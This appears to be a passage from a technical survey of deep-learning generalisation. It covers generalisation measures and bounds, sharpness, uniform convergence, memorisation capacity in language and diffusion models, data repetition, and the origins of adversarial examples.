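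## Whether any measured property of a network accounts for its generalisation

Researchers can also test these explanations by measuring trained networks. If networks generalise because their functions are simple, their weights are small or their solutions are flat, then that property should distinguish the networks that generalise well from those that do not.

A measure predicts the generalisation gap if it ranks networks correctly, bounds the gap if it guarantees that the gap does not exceed some number, and explains the gap if it identifies what makes it small. A held-out test set predicts and bounds the error very well, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that it is almost useless as a theory, because its result depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data.

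### Ten thousand networks and forty measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 measures on them. Their main analysis covers 2,187 settings on CIFAR-10, every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

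*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* scores each measure by Kendall's τ. For two networks picked at random, τ is the chance that the measure ranks their generalisation gaps correctly minus the chance that it ranks them wrongly, so guessing scores 0. But a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would still score 0.362. The paper therefore also computes τ among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and averages the results over all seven hyperparameters. On this controlled score, called Ψ, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

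| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral margin bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (random changes to the weights) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
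| Sharpness bound (worst-case changes) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound did worst. In about 77% of pairs, the network with the larger bound had the smaller generalisation gap. Much of this failure came from depth, since deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. Dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network and adds up the products, did much better than the other norms.

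The best measure was how far one can change the weights in the worst direction, scaling each change to the weight's size, before training error reaches 10%. It ranked about 74% of pairs of networks correctly, and on Ψ it scored higher than the true generalisation gap with noise of two percentage points added.

Sharpness may rank networks well without causing the generalisation gap, because a hyperparameter such as the learning rate may change both. Jiang and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing how well a measure predicts which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed only about 5% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for the blurred true gap. They call their method a small step towards identifying causes, and they tested only fairly small convolutional networks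 on two image datasets.

### Measures that fail somewhere

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should predict well in every setting it claims to cover, so they scored each measure by its worst result, since an average can hide systematic failures. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as three layers and four. They trained ten networks with different random seeds at each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks for each pair of settings, and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalisation gap. They left out comparisons where the gaps differed too little to distinguish from noise.

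Each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. One bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail this test, so the breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the generalisation gap, although some norm-based bounds grew with the data in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. When depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. Every measure also failed badly in at least one comparison of widths, but extra width changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

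A bound can also be correct even if the quantity it depends on doesn't cause generalisation. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector giving every training example an output margin of at least 1. Its error has a provable bound that grows with the length, or norm, of that vector. But halving the vector after training leaves every prediction, and therefore the error, unchanged. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the norm is a joint effect of the data and the algorithm. It can be informative about the error when the algorithm is left alone, but stop being so when someone changes the norm directly.

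More recently, *Position* (2025) also argued that many generalisation measures are fragile.

### Flatness and rescaling

Sharpness did best in the large study, but Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already raised a strong objection to it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that two networks can compute the same function and differ enormously in sharpness.

The smallest example is a network with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = a·relu(bx). Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 changes no output. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, and the loss is ½(f(1) − 1)². Any positive a and b with ab = 1 fit it exactly. The second derivatives of the loss at such a point form the matrix

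[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ],

whose largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is a² + b². With a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is 100.01. The second network is fifty times sharper and makes exactly the same predictions. A larger factor would make it sharper still, without limit.

Measuring flatness by volume does not help. The region where the loss stays below a small threshold follows the curve ab = 1 outwards for ever. It gets thinner as a grows, but only in proportion to 1/a, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers is infinitely flat in this sense. (The volume hypothesis avoids this problem because its volumes are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.)

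The objection shows that sharpness depends on how the weights express a function, but sharpness may still be informative about the networks that training produces. With a step size of 0.1, for instance, gradient descent cannot settle at a sharpness above 20, so it would not stay at a = 10 and b = 0.1.

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021, repairs the measure by letting each weight change only by a fixed fraction of its own size. If both weights in the example grow by 10%, the output rises from 1 to 1.21 whether the weights start at 1 and 1 or at 10 and 0.1, so the loss rises equally.

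Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and newer networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should have made generalisation easier to predict. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' error rates varied greatly on some special test sets, from about 45% to 95% on one, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

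Neither group had necessarily reached a minimum of the training loss, where sharpness has its clearest meaning. So Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better. But across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the outputs. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without that correction.

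Sharpness correlated much more consistently with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, but whether flatter networks made better predictions depended on the task. A high learning rate often helps a residual network trained from scratch. But CLIP, an image model, has already been trained on a huge collection of pictures and captions, and fine-tuning it at a high rate damages features that work well on unusual images. In the CLIP experiments, the flatter networks did worse on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet.

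A simpler model shows why no single version of sharpness can suit all data. Suppose a network predicts β·x, where each entry of β is the product of two trainable weights. For suitably scaled inputs, one measure of average sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling the weights equals the sum of the absolute entries of β, and the corresponding worst-case measure equals the largest absolute entry. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 on both measures, while (½, ½, ½, ½) scores 2 on the average measure and ½ on the worst-case measure. The sparse solution is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the evenly spread one is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which solution predicts better depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many. Even on a sparse task where Andriushchenko and colleagues knew the right measure, its rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8.

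Supporters of flatness cite sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to have low loss throughout a small ball around its weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes consistent gains from it across architectures and datasets. But the method changes the whole course of training, so the gains may not come from the flatness of the final solution. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites earlier work in which relative flatness, another measure that rescaling does not change, correlated strongly with generalisation.

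The two bodies of evidence are compatible if flatness helps only for some tasks and architectures. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) takes roughly this position. It argues that sharpness should be judged against the complexity of the function the network has learned, without assuming that flatter is better. That seems right, but it would mean that we can't predict how well a network generalises from curvature alone.

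### A classifier that fails on its reflected training set

The bounds' method of proof is a further problem. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) first measured how two spectral bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST by SGD with a batch size of one. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data would cut the error by almost two-thirds and multiply the bounds by nearly five. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting point as m increased, which outweighed the larger m in the bounds' denominator. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

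They then built a linear example in which uniform convergence fails no matter how one applies it. Each input has a signal part with few entries and a noise part with very many. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D independent normal entries with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the m training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the labelled noise vectors.

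In this example, m is 1,000 and D is a million. We multiply each score by the true label, so a positive result means a correct prediction.

- On a new input, the signal contributes 2mu·2u = 4. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because the new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 new inputs.
- On a training example, the noise vector also meets itself in the sum, which adds about 32. The total is about 36, and the classifier gets every training example right.
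- Now reflect the training set by reversing the sign of every noise part and keeping the signals and labels. The noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

A uniform-convergence guarantee may fail on a share δ of possible training sets, where the theorem assumes δ is at most a quarter. The guarantee must hold on all the remaining sets for every classifier in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from those remaining sets.

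The reflected sets cannot all be discarded. Because the noise is symmetric, a reflected set is exactly as probable as the original, and it is itself an ordinary training set for another classifier. Discarding a quarter of the sets removes a member from at most half of the set-and-reflection pairs. In each remaining pair, the guarantee has to cover a classifier with under 0.01% test error but 100% error on one of the two sets. The guaranteed gap must therefore be at least 99.99%, even though every classifier in the class is nearly perfect.

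This argument requires a two-sided guarantee, which limits the difference between sample error and true error in both directions. On the reflected set, the sample error is far above the true error, which is harmless in practice. A one-sided guarantee would limit only how far the true error exceeds the sample error, and in this class that excess is never more than 0.01%. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are all fundamentally two-sided.

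They also found the effect in a trained network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell steadily with more data. To make the bad set, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified the whole set, even with about 60,000 training points, because its boundary bent around each training example. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training data. The experiment supports this for one artificial task, but does not show that the boundaries of image classifiers have the same form.

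### Applying the guarantee to a substitute

If the irregularities cause the trouble, one can remove them before applying uniform convergence. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned function h with a surrogate q and split the gap into three terms:

gap of h = (true error of h − true error of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h).

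This holds for any q, since the extra terms cancel. The aim is to choose a surrogate q from a class small enough for uniform convergence to bound the middle term, and to bound the other two terms by different means. In the linear example above, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that makes no errors, and h errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 new inputs.

Their main application is the minimum-norm fit in linear regression. They first confirm that uniform convergence fails there too, because no class that contains the learned predictor with probability above two-thirds has a small two-sided bound. Their surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's generalisation gap, and the calculation behind benign overfitting shows that the fitted noise adds little error to new predictions. An early version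 of the paper claimed to need weaker conditions than Bartlett and colleagues, but it contained an error, and the corrected theorem assumes the same conditions as theirs.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part it does not. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that a bound on the cleaned-up classifier does not fully explain why the original generalises. For a deep network trained on photographs, nobody knows the noise-free labels or which weights hold the irregularities.

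### What a tight bound has to assume

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a generalisation bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data source. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, they prove that no bound computed only from the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any such bound is sometimes wrong by at least about 1/8.

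A simple case shows how an estimate of error based only on the training set and the learned function can fail. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs, and the function class can label them in every possible way. A learner sees at most half of them and returns a function h that fits their labels. If h is the true rule, its error is 0. But if a coin toss decided the label of each unseen input, h is wrong on about half of those, or at least a quarter of all inputs. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so the estimate is too, and it must miss one of the two errors by at least 1/8. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source, so they are not confined to a few contrived sources.

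Tailoring a bound to the algorithm that produced the function helps only if the algorithm learns little. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function is easy to assess, because its training error is a reliable estimate of its true error. Suppose instead that an algorithm learns some parity rules, of the kind in the three-bit task, from too few examples to single out one rule. When two rules fit the examples, it returns the one it is biased towards. Its error is 0 if that rule is true and ½ if the other is, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. An estimate based only on the data and the algorithm is the same in both cases, so it must be off by at least ¼ in one of them. The algorithm's bias, which lets it learn from few examples, therefore also prevents anyone from certifying its success without knowing whether the bias suits the data.

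Gastpar and colleagues think their first theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds, the spectral and path norms, PAC-Bayes measures of flatness and some compression bounds, though they acknowledge that others classify these differently. The theorem implies that each such bound must be loose for many combinations of algorithm and data, so one cannot know in advance that it will be tight without making assumptions about the algorithm and data. The bounds remain valid guarantees, and a compression bound, for instance, can still be useful on data that simple functions fit.

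A held-out test set avoids this limit by using extra data, but it does not explain why a network generalises. The other bounds that can avoid the limit are those for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data source, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that future work concentrate on them. One example is the benign-overfitting theorem, which places conditions on the variances of the inputs. A comparable theorem for image networks would need an equally precise description of how photographs relate to their labels, which the feature-learning view does not yet provide.

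## Whether modern models are trained to the point of memorising

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same data many times over, until the classifiers fitted nearly all of it. Large language models train on far larger datasets and often go through most of the text only once. If they never fit their training data, much of the original puzzle may not apply to them. One can check this by comparing how much information a model can store with how much its training data contain.

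### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity with random text, which contains no pattern to learn. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704. The better a trained model predicts the strings, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode them using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.

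As the number of strings grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no text. The true capacity could be higher, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

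The figure also depends on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to learn random answers to short arithmetic questions.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is 0.18 bits per token. The language model in Finzi and colleagues' example has a training loss of about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. This is roughly the information in each token that the model cannot predict from the preceding text. To store its whole corpus, the model would need about sixteen times its capacity. If it used all its capacity for memorising, its training loss would be only about 0.12 nats per token below its loss on new text. This estimate is much smaller than the 1.8 nats in Finzi and colleagues' bound, but it relies on a measured capacity and is not a guarantee. Many models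 have even less capacity per token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token.

The small Inception, by contrast, has more capacity than it needs to memorise its training labels. The labels of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 166,000 bits. If each of the network's 1.65 million weights can store between 0.785 and 3.6 bits, the network could store 8 to 36 times that amount.

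A language model can still memorise some passages. With 0.18 bits of capacity per training token, it could store about 6% of its corpus word for word, most likely the passages that occur many times. Morris and colleagues trained models on real text with duplicates removed. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen, so the successful completions came from generalisation.

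Morris and colleagues also found double descent with real text. Test loss rose as the size of the dataset, measured in bits, approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset was larger. They suggest this may happen because a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. But models don't always need to fill their capacity to generalise. The small Inception and many of Song and Ye's transformers on modular division generalised with plenty of capacity to spare.

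### A single pass over fresh data

If a model sees each example only once, its training loss approximates its test loss. At each step, the trainer computes the loss on a new batch before updating the weights. The weights do not yet depend on that batch, so its average loss differs from the expected loss on new data only by chance. The simple guarantee for a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data applies again, without a bound over the whole hypothesis class. In practice, the estimate is slightly optimistic because real corpora contain near-duplicates.

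Training in a single pass does not explain why the loss gets low, since Barak and colleagues' parity networks were also trained only on fresh examples and stayed at chance for a long time. It also does not explain why so little data is enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, roughly 20 billion times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training set. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but almost any long passage a model is given in use is new to it. To predict such a passage well, the model must have learned regularities that hold beyond its training text.

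The original puzzle also applies whenever data are scarce. By the same rough arithmetic, a language model has enough capacity to store its whole training corpus if the corpus has fewer than about 1.2 tokens per parameter (3.6 divided by 2.9). Fine-tuning often uses far fewer, since it trains a large model on a small set of examples. Networks also generalise when they are trained on the same data many times, and the gap between training and test error doesn't measure how much the repetition harms their performance.

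### The cost of reusing data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured this cost directly. They compared a network trained for t steps on a fixed training set with an identical one trained for t steps on examples that are always new:

test error = (test error after t steps on fresh data) + (extra error from reusing data).

They call the second term the bootstrap error. It can be small even when the generalisation gap is large. A network with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 10 percentage points, but if training for the same number of steps on fresh data would also have given 10% test error, then reusing data did not raise the test error and the bootstrap error is zero.

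The comparison needs far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy of each network for 100 passes over 50,000 of these images and another for a single pass over 5 million, so both took the same number of steps. They stopped the comparison early if the first copy's training error fell to 1%, because after that the first copy hardly changes while the second keeps improving.

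The two copies usually ended with similar test errors, although one had seen a hundred times as many different images. This held for a residual network, a perceptron and a vision transformer. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two errors often differed by no more than 3 points. A test with real photographs, sorted into hunting dogs and birds, gave similar results. The first copy made 120 passes over 10,000 photographs. The second made fewer than eight passes over 155,000, so it still saw repeated images and only approximated training on fresh data.

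Another comparison was between a convolutional network with 6.6 million weights and a fully connected counterpart with 1.17 billion, which can compute every function the smaller network can. Both nearly fitted the 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network predicted new images much better. It was ahead by almost the same amount when both were trained on fresh data, because it learned faster. The usual explanation, that gradient descent leads it to a better solution among those that fit the training set, does not apply there, since there is no fixed training set to fit.

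On this view, a larger training set helps mainly because the network takes longer to fit it and so has more time to improve. Random cropping and flipping helped a residual network in the same way. This view may also explain why the same designs suit both small and huge datasets. ResNet-101, for example, can memorise the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 but not a billion Instagram images, yet it is competitive on both.

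The results look better partly because Nakkiran and colleagues measured "soft error", which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose 80% of the images of some kind have label A and 20% label B. A network trained on endless fresh data would learn these probabilities and always predict A, so it would be wrong 20% of the time. A network that has fitted every label tends to predict A for about 80% of such images and B for the rest, so it would be wrong 32% of the time. The soft error is 32% for both, so it does not show the 12 points of ordinary error that reusing data added. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous labels, and the differences in ordinary error there were often fairly small too.

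The "fresh" images also came from a generator that had learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, so they may be less varied than new photographs would be. The bootstrap error was larger for small training sets and without random cropping and flipping. It was also large for linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Reusing training examples can therefore do harm, and the framework does not explain why it does so little harm for image classifiers.

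Where reusing training data does little harm, explaining why a network generalises means explaining why it learns quickly from fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, starting from either an early stage or the end of its ImageNet pretraining. The fully pretrained version predicted new images better, and it also learned faster when every image was fresh. This helps explain why fine-tuning on a small dataset works, since a network that learns in a few steps needs to reuse little data. The experiment leaves open why the pretrained features make learning faster.

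### Why wider networks may be easier to train

If learning speed matters so much, extra width may help because it makes optimisation easier. A popular explanation is that a wide network is more likely to contain a "lottery ticket", a small subnetwork whose random starting weights allow it to learn the task by itself.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, reject this explanation because it treats subnetworks as if they learned independently. They argue that disturbing the weights around a winning subnetwork can make it fail. In their account, extra width gives gradient descent more directions in which to leave a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is high but every small step increases it. Bad minima also become rarer relative to good ones as the network gets wider.

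As a crude model, suppose that at a point where the gradient is zero, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. The point traps gradient descent only if the loss curves up in every direction, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 with 10 directions and 1 in 10³⁰ with 100. The directions in a real network are not independent, so these numbers mean little, but extra directions can give gradient descent a way out of a point that would otherwise trap it.

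The ability to leave bad minima explains why wide networks reach a low training loss, but it doesn't directly explain why they predict better. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the narrowest networks also fitted all their training images and still did worse on new ones. The bootstrap results suggest a connection, because if a network that reuses data behaves much like one that sees fresh data, whatever makes the expected loss on new data easier to reduce will also improve its predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that residual networks of several widths had similar test errors whether they reused data or saw fresh data. This fits the idea, but nobody has shown that escape directions cause wide networks to predict better.

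### Learning first, memorising later

Training on reused data can stay close to training on fresh data only until the network starts to memorise. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated when memorisation starts in a simple case. Their network averages the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight. The labels depend on a single direction in the input, plus noise. They grew the network and the dataset together, keeping about three times as many hidden-layer weights as examples.

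If the output weights start small, training has three stages. In the first, the hidden units align with the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together. This takes about the same time at any width. In the long second stage, test error barely changes. The third stage begins after a time roughly proportional to m, when the network starts to fit the noise. Training error then falls to zero, test error rises, and the hidden units lose their alignment. By the end, the network predicts no better than a kernel method with fixed features.

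The delay arises because fitting noise requires large weights. According to Bartlett's 1996 theorem, a network of this kind can fit noisy labels exactly only if its output weights reach about √m, and gradient descent increases them slowly. A network that starts with weights that large skips some or all of the feature-learning stage and predicts worse.

Montanari and Urbani derived these stages with an approximation from statistical physics, and simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with it. They proved only a much weaker result, that overfitting cannot start before a time of about m^¼. For 10,000 hidden units, this bound is 10 time units, while the approximation puts the start of overfitting at about 10,000. The rise in test error also depends on the noise in the labels. Test error did not rise when Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for thousands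 of passes.

The timing matters more for diffusion models, because a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly copies it. These models learn to remove noise from images, and generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss returns an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. When little noise is left, nearly all the weight falls on one training image, so generation ends with a copy of it. A diffusion model can produce new images only if training does not reach this minimum.

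Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to any other. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. With about 330 photographs, copying starts at the same time as image quality stops improving, and with fewer it starts earlier.

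The delay before copying was still proportional to the size of the dataset when every training step used all the examples, so copying does not start later in large datasets only because the model sees each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the shape of the function the network has to learn. A denoiser that copies must change abruptly between one training image and the next, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first. The smooth part is nearly the same for the training set as for the whole data source, so the model generalises until it learns the abrupt part. They derived the same two times in a simplified model with random features and Gaussian data. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the copying function, so training can continue indefinitely without copying.

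These experiments used networks of 1 to 16 million parameters and plain SGD with momentum. In tests on artificial data with Adam, which most practitioners use, both times also appeared, but after far fewer steps. Earlier studies showed that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images, so the delay does not protect every practical system.

Larger networks memorised a given dataset sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling a network's width roughly halved both the time it took to generate good images and the time it took to start copying its training images. Song and Ye found that the time a transformer needs to memorise random answers depends almost entirely on f, the share of its capacity that the answers fill. It needs about 12 · e^(11.1f) passes through the data, which is about 37 passes when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity and about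 3,100 when they fill half. In their account, grokking starts at roughly the model size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule. Montanari and Urbani found that larger networks overfit later, but their datasets grow with the network, so this does not contradict the finding for a fixed dataset.

### When text is repeated

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers of language models increasingly repeat their training data. Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors proposed an early scaling law for repeated data in 2023. Such laws can describe repeated tokens losing value with each pass, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) argues that they cannot describe repetition that increases the loss. It adds a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, and reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated text. In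 *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard Chinchilla law because it adds separate terms for model size and data size, and so predicts the same benefit from a larger model however little text there is. A law that links the two fits repeated data much better.

Regularisation reduces the damage. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, a very strong weight decay of 1.0 cut overfitting by about 70%. Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict the next token with random parts of the preceding text hidden, and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

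*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how well language models can perform when text is limited but computing power is not. With standard settings, more passes and more parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual strength, and with it the loss kept falling as the model grew. By also combining several models, the paper estimated that very large ones could match the baseline with 5.17 times less data, at a scale of 200 million tokens. By the rough arithmetic above, a model with about 160 million parameters already has the capacity to memorise that much text. Very large language models can therefore generalise well from text they could memorise. In these experiments, however, they needed a strong explicit penalty to do so, whereas Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers lost little accuracy without one.

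## Why networks that generalise have adversarial examples: fragile features and geometry

Accurate networks can misclassify images that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. Some researchers attribute this to the data, which may contain useful but fragile patterns. Others look for the cause in how networks represent what they learn, or in the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

### Many small changes that add up

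A linear classifier computes the score w·x. If an attacker may change each input number by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every one of them by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which is ε times n times the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays equally small however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that this is enough to produce adversarial examples.

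Suppose a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each 0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The attack changes the score by about 1.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.035. The attack's effect is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to chosen changes by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of inputs. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that noise did little harm at sizes where chosen changes fooled the network every time.

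*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that the error of a logistic regression classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when an attack changed the pixels by ε = 0.25. Digits stay readable after such a change because their pixels are nearly all black or white. The paper attacks a deep network by treating it as linear near the image. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step, the fast gradient sign method, made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

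Such a crude attack should work only if the network is roughly linear around its inputs. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where networks pass from one linear piece to the next, and found more of these transitions along the attack direction than along random ones. It concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false, which seems too strong. The finding rules out exact linearity, but the effects of small input changes can still add up across neighbouring pieces if their slopes are similar.

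A more serious gap is that having many inputs does not alone make a linear classifier fragile. If two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel, the difference between their scores grows with the number of pixels, just as the attack's effect does, so changing each pixel by 0.03 does not change the predicted class. The attack works when the classifier relies on many inputs that each differ only slightly between the classes.

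For example, suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and each of 3,072 inputs is 0.05y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each input alone barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average is right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.1 against the label, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the sign is wrong 99.7% of the time.

### Features that are useful but fragile

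Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that image datasets are full of clues like these. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is γ-robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each input:

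average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the example above, each input is about 0.05-useful, and the attack lowers that average to −0.05.

Ordinary training favours any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this in a model where each class is a normal distribution. In a simple case with two features, the first is the label y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40.

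| Features used | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when an attacker can move the input by 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84 | 79 |
| Both | 99 | 9 |

The second feature provides most of the improvement in accuracy and nearly all of the fragility. In this model, training against an attacker has the same effect as assuming extra noise in every direction, so it reduces the weight on the second feature. But accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds a different one that is accurate but fragile.

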